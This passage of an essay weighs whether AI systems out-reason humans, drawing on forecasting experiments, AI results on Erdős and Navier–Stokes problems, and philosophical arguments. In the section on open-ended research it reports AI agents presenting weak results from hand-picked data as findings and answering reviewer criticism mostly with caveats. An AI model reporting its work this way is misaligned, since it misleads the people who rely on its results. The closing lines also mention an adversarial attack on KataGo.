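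AI forecasters may also have improved for reasons other than better research. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the bias, information and noise model to study what a language model learns from training on forecasting. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about news events whose outcomes were already known. The model saw only news from before each event. They made five versions, each with a different formula for turning accuracy into a reward. All five formulas were *proper scoring rules*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes.

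On 965 new questions, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.186, and the five trained versions scored between 0.165 and 0.173. Lower bias was the largest part of the improvement in every trained version, though in one it was barely ahead of better information. Lower bias reduced the score by 3.7% to 6.6%, and better information reduced it by 1.3% to 3.7%. The effect of changes in noise ranged from a 2.6% reduction to a 1.6% increase. The trained versions gave low probabilities more often than the untrained model did. Since only 28.5% of the events in the test happened, the trained versions had probably learned not to overestimate the chance of change.

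Training people in the Good Judgment Project had mainly reduced noise, so the language model seems to have improved in a different way. The two results are not fully comparable, because noise among people includes disagreements between forecasters, while Turtel and colleagues drew all the forecasts for each version from a single model. They did find some inconsistency in the untrained model. Taking the median of five of its answers lowered its Brier score from 0.187 to 0.179.

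The experiment compares a model with its own earlier version, not with people. No study seems to have measured how much bias, information and noise each contribute to the gap between AI systems and superforecasters. Turtel and colleagues, who include Satopää, suggest comparing AI systems with human forecasters in future work. If AI systems turned out to have less noise but no more information than superforecasters, that would support the steadiness claim.

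A finding of more information would be harder to interpret, because in this model γ rises both when a forecaster reads more and when she draws better conclusions from what she has read. Researchers could separate the two by giving superforecasters everything that an AI system had found and ample time to study and discuss it. If the superforecasters then became more accurate than the system, its strength would be its research. If the two remained equally accurate, the system's reasoning from the same evidence would be about as good as theirs.

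### The companion prediction about persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had outperformed debate champions and had been nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't clearly refute the prediction, because people often donate willingly, so a donation need not go against the donor's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this point about an earlier experiment in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity. Their allowance for limited patience also matters, because a system that answers every objection without becoming tired or irritated might win without having better arguments. A fairer test of its reasoning would give human persuaders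 time to prepare and colleagues who could take over when they tired.

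## Do AI results in mathematics show new reasoning or long search?

Mathematical proofs are easier to judge than the predictions in forecasting contests, because chance plays no part in whether a proof is valid and software such as Lean can check a formal proof immediately. Open problems are also a harder test of the claim that AI systems only reason more consistently than humans. If an AI system solves a problem that rested experts, with colleagues and libraries to help them, failed to solve for decades, lapses of attention are a poor explanation for the experts' failure.

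Some problems listed as open have had little attention, however, and a few have already been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems on a website, replied that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

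### Four questions

Four questions help to separate new reasoning from long search:

1. How many experts had tried to solve the problem? If few had, a patient graduate student might have managed it too.
2. Was the method already in the literature? Applying a known method may take only wide reading and persistence.
3. How many attempts and how much computing did the solution take? One success in three attempts suggests skill, while one in a million suggests search.
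4. Do specialists call the central idea new?

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay published in August 2026, the Fields medallist Terence Tao complains that most of the evidence does not come from controlled tests. Developers announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human help. Novelty is also hard to judge. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed may solve even a famously difficult problem, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

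### The unit distance problem

Suppose someone marks *n* points on a flat sheet and counts the pairs that lie exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that the largest possible count grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture.

Many experts had worked on the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom list it as one of three Erdős problems solved by AI that were famous in their fields and the subject of numerous papers. They call these solutions a "watershed moment". The method was partly old, because the model used techniques from algebraic number theory that people working on such problems did not usually use (Yang-Hui He, 2026, *Calabi-Yau at 50*). The mathematician Will Sawin has since found a better proof, so people could evidently follow the argument and improve on it.

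Breadth of knowledge helps explain this result. Few people know both fields well, and although a team could have combined them, no team found the connection in 80 years. It is harder to say how much searching the AI did. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the most impressive AI results in mathematics have come from inside companies that disclose little about how they got them.

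### Sixty-eight open problems

Epoch AI therefore ran its own test. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems then open, favouring those that seemed most interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of them would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal. Each AI model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, no human help and no internet access. It had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean.

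A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in that run, but Epoch AI did not count this result because it cost $405. The researchers then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, it solved five problems at a total cost of more than $220,000.

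| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Luck is a poor explanation for the first two rows. On an initial reading, Adamczewski and Bloom think there are three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74, and three among the four proofs of problem 126.

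### A short proof that people had missed

Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, has a proof that is easy to outline. The conjecture can be described using a group of *n* people, some of whom are friends. A *tree* is a connected pattern of friendships without closed loops, such as a chain of four people or one person with three friends. According to the conjecture, a group with more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 friendships must contain every tree of *k* people, as long as *n* is at least *k*.

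For ten people and trees of four people, the formula gives 10, so 11 friendships are enough. Ten may not be enough, because if the people sit in a circle and each is friends only with the two beside them, nobody has the three friends that one of these trees requires.

Astra's proof counts the same thing in two ways:

1. Line up the *n* people in every possible order. For each line, count the friends of the person at the front, then add up these counts. Each person is at the front of (*n* − 1)! lines, and each friendship counts once for each friend. With *m* friendships, the total is 2*m*(*n* − 1)!.
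2. Now pick any tree of *k* people. An inductive argument, which deduces each case from smaller ones, shows that the same total is at most (*k* − 2)*n*! + *C*. Here *C* counts cases in which the tree appears in the line with a chosen member at the front.
3. If the group does not contain the tree, *C* is zero. Then 2*m*(*n* − 1)! is at most (*k* − 2)*n*!, which means that *m* is at most (*k* − 2)*n*/2. A group with more friendships than that must contain the tree.

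It was already easy to prove that twice as many friendships would be enough. Specialists had clearly tried hard to prove the full conjecture, since they had done so in many special cases. The proof uses two standard techniques, counting one thing in two ways and induction. The new part seems to be the choice of what to count, together with a bound that makes the induction work. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant", but they have not said how original it is.

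Consistency explains this result poorly, because a short proof takes little stamina to read or write, and specialists were not tired or distracted for 64 years. Long search is a better explanation, since the model may have tried and dropped many ways of counting. But the successful attempt took only 20 hours, which is a modest search compared with the work of a whole field, even if the model worked much faster than a person.

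### What the success rate says about endurance

The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Spending about eleven times as much in total raised the number of solutions from two to five. Epoch AI attempted 56 of the 63 conjectures that Astra never solved two to five times each, and all 172 attempts failed. If the average chance of success had been 2% per attempt, all 172 would fail at most 3% of the time. Repeated attempts helped with a few problems near the limit of Astra's ability but made no visible difference to the rest.

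The other four models had the same time and money and were equally tireless, but they solved nothing. Some of them do very well on hard problems that people have already solved. He reports that Claude Fable reached about 90% on FrontierMath Tier 4. On the 68 open conjectures, Claude Fable 5 scored zero. This is what we would expect if the steadiness claim is right and the model reliably does what experts can do but no more.

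However, a Tier 4 answer is a single number, while the Erdős test requires a full formal proof. The written proof for the unit distance problem was 18 pages, and a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised. A model could therefore find the right argument but run out of money before it finished formalising it.

Endurance matters most in that kind of translation. He recounts that Claude completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, in about 14 million lines of Lean. A team of experts had expected the project to take most of a decade. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so Claude's work required great persistence but no new theorem.

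### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. A $1 million Millennium Prize Problem asks whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, produced by an unreleased model, that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force, but the question remains open for a fluid without one. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole.

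The proof is probably correct. It passed a check in Lean, and NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported two weeks later that mathematicians believed it was technically sound. But the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, had not accepted the proof when OpenAI announced it, and He's November account still lists it as unconfirmed.

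Experts had worked on the problem for decades and were getting close to a solution. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told NPR that everyone expected it to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had just found a breakdown in the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours of their work. Buckmaster and Alpöge allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas, and OpenAI denies this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

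The search was huge. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 AI agents that worked in parallel and reached the proof in 88 hours. That is up to 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years for one person working full time. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, so each wrote far more per hour than a person could.

People also steered the work. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, and after one group solved a related problem about the Euler equations, they moved more agents to Navier–Stokes. They then used another AI tool to pass the most useful findings between groups.

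Specialists are struggling to extract the central idea from a 166-page manuscript, so they can't yet say how new it is. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". Of the results described here, this one fits the long-search explanation best. But thousands of agents running earlier models could presumably have tried the problem too, and OpenAI credits the result partly to a sharp improvement in the model.

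### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. OpenAI did not publish the prompts. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

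On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, assumptions or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. By late November about 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most results to be right or repairable, but thinks some unchecked proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

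The most famous claims in the release, such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science, therefore don't count as evidence until specialists or a proof checker confirm them. Some less famous claims already count as evidence. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 problems by 29 October, many through OpenAI's release.

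OpenAI says the average result in the release used about as much computing as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. If that is roughly true of the Erdős problems, a better model is a more likely explanation for the jump from five solutions to 17 than a longer search. But a few results may have used far more computing than the average, which also excludes failures.

OpenAI's earlier figures have the same weakness. In August it announced ten results from Astra and said finding them cost about $2,000, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That is about $200 each, similar to the cost of the cheaper solutions in Epoch AI's test, where most of the money went on failed attempts.

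### Research without a proof checker

In most fields, no program can confirm that a piece of research is finished. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research of this kind. They gave an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It had six days and $3,000 of model use to write its own paper on each question, and the original authors then graded the agent's papers.

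The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas closely resembled those of the original authors. But the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. The authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both agents fell short despite having enough time. They finished with hours to spare and spent less than half of their model budget. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, and never recommended accepting a paper. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar results.

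Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written what they were reading. They might also have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who doubt that machines can far surpass people at most real-world tasks, helped to run the study. The models were older than Astra. Still, the agents' failure to use their time suggests that a system that doesn't tire can still stop too early. In the Erdős test, an incomplete proof always failed the check, so an agent had a clear reason to continue. With a research paper, the agent had to judge for itself whether the work was good enough and what to try next.

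### What mathematicians think

Many mathematicians have quickly changed their minds about AI. In October 2025 Tao thought AI was most valuable as an assistant that saved time on tasks such as literature searches. By August 2026 he was asking how mathematics should adapt if AI could soon do a reasonable share of research tasks, though he presented this as a working assumption rather than his own forecast. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields medallist, said in December 2025 that AI was useful mainly for writing and transcription. In August 2026 he reported that the best models surpassed him on some tasks, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

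In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, notes for a July lecture, Williamson (2026) calls recent progress "both surprising and confronting". He suggests that 2026 may be the most significant year for mathematics since Euclid, and describes AI as an "unbelievably capable assistant". After the October release, Michael Douglas of Harvard spoke of a new era, while Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the manuscripts as AI garbage.

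The most common reservation is about whether people understand the proofs. Tao argues that a proof nobody can properly explain is incomplete, even if software has verified it. This is a judgement about what mathematics is for, not about the machine's ability to solve problems. But without a proper explanation, it is harder to tell whether the machine produced a new idea.

Other mathematicians point out that solving problems is only part of the work. Daniel Litt wrote in February 2026 that, in his own research, working out what the crucial intermediate results should be is often much harder than proving them. He and his colleagues have proposed testing this ability by asking an AI system to produce, without human guidance, a clear conjecture that is hard and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. He thinks no system has yet passed with a major conjecture. Some mathematicians suspect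 that OpenAI's model posed some of the October questions itself, because they were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. OpenAI has not said whether the model did.

### Trying known methods

Mathematicians also spend much of their time trying known methods, and Adamczewski and Bloom observe that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas in new ways. An AI system that works this way is doing something mathematicians do. If it differed from them only in making more attempts, its success would support the claim that AI systems reason for longer but no better.

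Blindly trying combinations of techniques would not get far. If a field has 1,000 techniques and a proof uses three of them in the right order, there are a billion possibilities. Testing one every second would take about 32 years, and in 20 hours a program could test only 72,000. A model that finds a proof in 20 hours must be good at guessing which combinations are promising, which is much of what people mean by mathematical intuition.

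Nobody has measured whether a model's guesses are better than an expert's or only more numerous. Epoch AI has published full records of some of its attempts, so researchers could count the approaches a model dropped before it succeeded. They could then ask specialists who had not seen the solution to rank all the approaches, including the successful one, by how promising they looked. If the specialists ranked the successful approach near the top, the model's advantage would lie mainly in carrying out more of the work. If they ranked it near the bottom, the model would have shown better judgement, at least on that problem.

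Tests on open problems also favour the machine in one way, because they include only problems that people have failed to solve. The First Proof project instead uses research problems that mathematicians have recently solved but not published, so the human score is perfect from the start. In its second round, at least one of four AI systems produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems, usually for tens to hundreds of dollars each. Together, the two kinds of test suggest that people and machines can each solve some problems the other has not.

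The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed a stricter test of whether a machine can go beyond known methods. He would give a theorem prover an elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, withhold outside data and theory, and ask it to decide whether the conjecture is true. Pierre Deligne proved it in the 1970s with geometry that mathematicians had spent decades developing. To succeed, the machine would have to invent that theory or a substitute for it, much as AlphaZero learned chess without human games.

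## Is there reasoning that humans with time and tools could not do?

A machine that passed Sarnak's test would have repeated something people had already done, so it would not show that machines can do reasoning that people can't. Whether they can is a question that has to be argued from what minds and computers can do in principle. On one view, machines can surpass people only in speed and memory. On the other, a machine could think in ways that a person could not match even with unlimited time.

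### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that human brains can think anything a machine can, apart from limits of speed and memory. He reasons that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can imitate any other. He adds that people can overcome the limits of speed and memory with the same technology the machine uses.

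Deutsch applies this even to specialised parts of the brain. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he considers someone born without the part that produces mathematical insight. He argues that a device sending the same signals to the rest of the brain could give that person the missing ability.

The astrophysicist Martin Rees suspects that some ideas would remain incomprehensible to people even with extra speed and memory, just as chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory. David Deutsch, who thinks people are "universal explainers" able to explain anything that has an explanation, replied in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, he wrote that if extra speed and memory would not help, then Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which amounts to an appeal to the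 supernatural.

But something can have an explanation that people are unable to grasp. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, for example, and that doesn't make it supernatural. Deutsch could answer that people create explanations and chimpanzees don't, and that there is no higher threshold. That is a conjecture, however, and hard to test. As one participant in the online discussion pointed out, people can't think of what they are unable to think of, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that none exist.

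Patel objected that people differ too much. He cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said anyone without brain damage could in principle, but that these people lack the background knowledge or don't want to acquire it, just as someone may never want to learn Mandarin enough to do so. Patel replied that identical twins who grow up in different families have very similar IQ scores, which suggests a difference in hardware. Deutsch thought the cause might be something the researchers had not controlled for, such as how adults treat children who look a certain way. His view is difficult to refute if he can attribute any failure to missing knowledge or motivation.

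Deutsch's argument also concerns machines that create explanations, and he does not think chess programs do. He writes that every improvement in these programs since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from narrowing their search to moves likely to win. A thinking machine could instead decide to play for an interesting position, or invent a new game. So his argument limits how far a future thinking machine could surpass people, but it does not imply that today's systems think as people do.

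### A person with paper and time

A second argument is that a language model works by multiplying and adding, so a person with enough paper and time could do the same calculations and produce the same answer. This reverses Turing's 1950 explanation that digital computers were meant to carry out any operation a human computer could. At the time, "computer" could still mean a person who calculated for a living.

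A person could not finish the computation behind a large model's answer by hand in a lifetime. Suppose a model has 100 billion *active parameters*, the adjustable numbers it uses for each token. Each parameter requires about one multiplication and one addition, so each token requires about 200 billion operations. At one operation a second, without sleep, a person would need more than 6,000 years to compute one token and more than six million to compute an answer of 1,000 tokens.

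Sharing the work helps only in theory. If eight billion people divided it perfectly, each token would take 25 seconds and the whole answer about seven hours. But if they made one error per million operations, they would make 200,000 errors per token, and checking everyone's work would at least double the amount of work.

The person would also need the 100 billion numbers, which come from training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each training token. With ten trillion tokens, doing that by hand would take more than ten million times the age of the universe. In practice the person would have to copy the numbers from a machine, and would then be carrying out a method the machine had learned.

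Following the steps is also different from understanding them. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. Chinese speakers pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to pass back answers that seem to come from a fluent speaker. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Critics replied that the person and the rulebook together might understand Chinese, even though the person alone does not.

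A participant in the online discussion of Deutsch made a similar point about his own childhood. At five he could have learned to follow the symbol-shuffling rules of logic, and in principle any computation consists of such steps. But he would not have known what the steps were for, and could not have worked them out again if he had forgotten them. Deutsch quotes a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." But unlike someone who spends 6,000 years producing one token, Einstein understood what he wrote down and could reason further from it.

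With enough paper and time, people could in principle reproduce any output of a model, but that doesn't mean they could understand the reasoning or could have found the method themselves.

### Faster minds and stronger minds

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind that is only faster than ours, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Presumably it would not, so speed alone can't turn every mind into a better one.

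The example shows that minds can differ in kind, but not that any mind differs from ours as ours does from a dog's. Deutsch would say that only one threshold matters, and that humans have crossed it and dogs have not. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like, but we would expect that difficulty whether or not strong superhumanity is possible.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three types of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so well that they far outperform any existing group. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. As evidence that the third type is possible, Bostrom points to other animals, and to people of normal general intelligence who lack one specific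 mental ability. Since some people lack an ability that most others have, all humans may lack abilities that another kind of mind could have.

A best-effort human baseline already includes time and colleagues, so it gives people some of the advantages of speed and collective superintelligence. Only quality superintelligence would clearly reason better. Bostrom also thought that each type could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, giving all three the same long-term reach. He thought present-day humanity has that reach too if it can build a superintelligence, so the human limit depends partly on what people can build.

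The AI researcher Kaj Sotala listed more specific advantages in a 2012 paper, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. He put them in four groups:

- **Hardware.** A digital mind could think faster and do more at once.
- **Self-improvement.** It could rewrite its own methods, change its motivation, or add new mental modules.
- **Cooperation.** It could copy itself and pass on skills directly.
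- **Freedom from human handicaps.** It could avoid people's faulty rules of thumb and self-serving beliefs.

Much of this list fits the claim that machines only reason more consistently and for longer. Speed lets a machine do more reasoning in the same time, and steady motivation keeps it working. Copying is a quick form of teaching. Avoiding a bias does make reasoning better, but people can correct many biases with a formula, as the students predicting grades could have done.

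A mental module that humans lack is the best candidate for a difference in kind between machine and human reasoning. People judge distances in three dimensions without effort because their brains evolved to do it. A machine could in principle have a similar ability in 20 dimensions. People can calculate distances in 20 dimensions, but they can't see at a glance that two points are close, so they might never notice a pattern that the machine would detect immediately.

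Sotala's later paper, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), gives a reason to expect less difference between human and AI reasoning. Sotala argues that human experts learn to pick out the smallest set of clues that tells them what to do. Because machine learning has the same goal, he expects AI systems to represent problems in roughly the way experts do. He still concludes that AI might master subjects that are currently too hard for people.

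### Four variables at once

In *How many variables can humans process?*, the psychologists Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) directly measured one limit, the number of interacting variables people can consider together. Variables *interact* when the effect of one depends on another. If a medicine helps women more than men, there is a two-way interaction between treatment and sex. If the gap between women and men is wider among older patients, the interaction is three-way. If this widening depends on whether patients smoke, it is four-way, and if that in turn depends on their diet, it is five-way.

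The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) tested 30 staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with this kind of data. They saw bar graphs of made-up results on everyday topics and had to complete partial descriptions to match them. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and one comment on the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". On five-way interactions, the participants did no better than chance.

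When experienced people perform no better than chance, the cause seems to be a limit of competence rather than occasional lapses, at least when they have to hold the whole problem in mind.

People usually avoid the limit by grouping things. Boing Boing's *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) describes a baker who thinks "add all the eggs" rather than tracking each egg. Halford and colleagues chose interactions because all the variables have to be considered together, which makes grouping difficult. Grouping also hides information. Someone who treats speed as a single quantity can easily compare two cars, but has to split it back into distance and time to work out what happens if the journey takes twice as long.

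Notation reduces the limit further. If each of five variables has two possible values, the graph has 32 bars. To measure the five-way interaction, a statistician adds the heights of the 16 bars for which an even number of variables have their second value, then subtracts the heights of the other 16. A person can do this with a pencil in a few minutes. But they can calculate the number correctly without any sense of how the five variables work together.

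Halford went further and said that people could not understand a five-dimensional world. Mathematicians routinely prove theorems about spaces with any number of dimensions, so the claim is too strong unless "understand" means "picture all at once".

Whether the limit permanently blocks people depends on the problem. If the heights of 32 bars follow no pattern, the shortest description is a list of those heights, and a machine has nothing more to understand than a person does. If the heights follow a pattern, someone can write a shorter description, and people can study it in parts. Machine reasoning would differ in kind from human reasoning only if some pattern's shortest description were still too complex for people to break into parts. Nobody has shown that such patterns are common in problems people care about. The experiment tested only people, so it can't show how a machine's limit compares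 with theirs.

### People who use AI

If pencils count as tools, AI systems may too. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that biology does not fix human ability. Modern people are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but modern knowledge and technology would make them "superintelligent" by comparison. They therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people.

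They treat chess as an exception because it rewards fast calculation. A person working with a chess program "can hardly do better than simply deferring" to it. They think speed matters little in most other work, and that people can automate the few tasks that need it. In a nuclear reactor, for example, automatic systems handle the tasks that need a fast response, while people control the reactor as a whole.

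In their reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and his colleagues accept that chance limits some tasks but see no reason for the limit to be at the human level. Human records keep falling, as larger populations produce more exceptional people and better tools help them. They suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor would have taken professional pundits to be the best possible forecasters in 1980, and individual superforecasters in 2010. They compare concluding that the current leader can't be beaten to seeing the fastest human run at 25 miles an hour and taking that for the speed of light.

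"On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines," a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, uses common arguments against superhuman machine intelligence to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a person. Two of its arguments are that size has several dimensions and that a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than the train alone, but a jumbo jet is larger than a person despite both points.

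Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that Alexander had argued mainly about biological limits, which they had already rejected. They don't think the best possible accuracy is fixed, since better polls would improve everyone's forecasts. AI can also help humans forecast better. They predict that AI and trained human teams will be nearly equal at forecasting because, unlike chess, it doesn't require huge amounts of calculation, so the teams can reach almost the best possible accuracy with simple tools. The Metaculus results so far fit that prediction.

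A later essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that the claim about people who use AI is true "by construction". Any improvement in AI also improves the people using it, so AI alone can never get ahead of them. Its example is "centaur chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. Vinge proposed such teams in 1993, and Garry Kasparov argued from 1998 until at least 2017 that they beat the strongest programs playing alone. The essay claims that the human had become useless by about 2013. It gives no match results for that date, but Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree about chess today.

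The critic also denies that speed explains the other successes. People had predicted the shapes of proteins with about 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. Those people already had computers, so this is good evidence that an AI system can outperform experts who use other tools. But laboratories can determine a protein's shape by experiment, often over months or years, and AlphaFold learned from their results. Its predictions are far more accurate than those people could make from the same information, but people with a laboratory and enough time could have found many of the answers.

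Measuring what a person adds means comparing the team with the AI system working alone. Suppose the machine in the earlier example solves 90 of the 100 problems and the person solves 80, including five that the machine gets wrong. A team that always knew whose answer to trust would solve 95. But if the person overrules the machine on those five and also on ten that it had right, the team solves only 85. The person helps only by recognising the machine's mistakes, and people don't always manage this. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone on the unpublished cases described earlier.

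If a team does best by deferring to the machine, the team's score is the machine's score. People still benefit from the machine and may decide what it works on, but they no longer contribute to the reasoning being tested. A human baseline that includes the machine can't show whether people could have reached the answer without it.

### Finding, checking and understanding

"Reasoning that people could not do" can mean that people are unable to find a solution, to check it, or to understand it, which here means explaining why it works and where else the idea would apply. Lacking one of these abilities doesn't imply lacking the others.

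People often fall behind AI in finding ideas before they lose the ability to reason with them. Specialists can read and check the Erdős–Sós proof that they had missed, and grandmasters could use some of AlphaZero's ideas once they had seen them.

People can also check what they don't understand. They can verify each step of a tablebase win that makes no sense to them as a whole, and the Navier–Stokes proof passed a software check before specialists could say what its central idea was. In other cases, people understand a proof's strategy but can't check every step themselves. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements and checked those by computer. Mathematicians understand why these arrangements are enough, but checking all the computer's work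 by hand would be hopeless.

Deutsch emphasises explanation most. In an interview with the Dutch research organisation TNO, *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), he says a chess computer can consider billions of possibilities and a person only a few hundred, but the person can explain. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later asked him about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could say why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence.

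However, such a success would not show that the machine's reasoning was beyond people. Physicists who understood its explanation could use the theory themselves. If none did, the theory might be too hard for any human, or the machine might have explained it badly. Years of failed attempts by several machines to explain it in different ways would make it more likely that the theory was too hard, but could not prove it.

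Experiments could still test the predictions of a theory that nobody understood. For a legal argument or a long-term policy, there may be no such test, and people would have to rely on the system's record on questions they could check. That record may not cover the case that matters. KataGo, for example, had an excellent record against people before anyone tried the ring attack.
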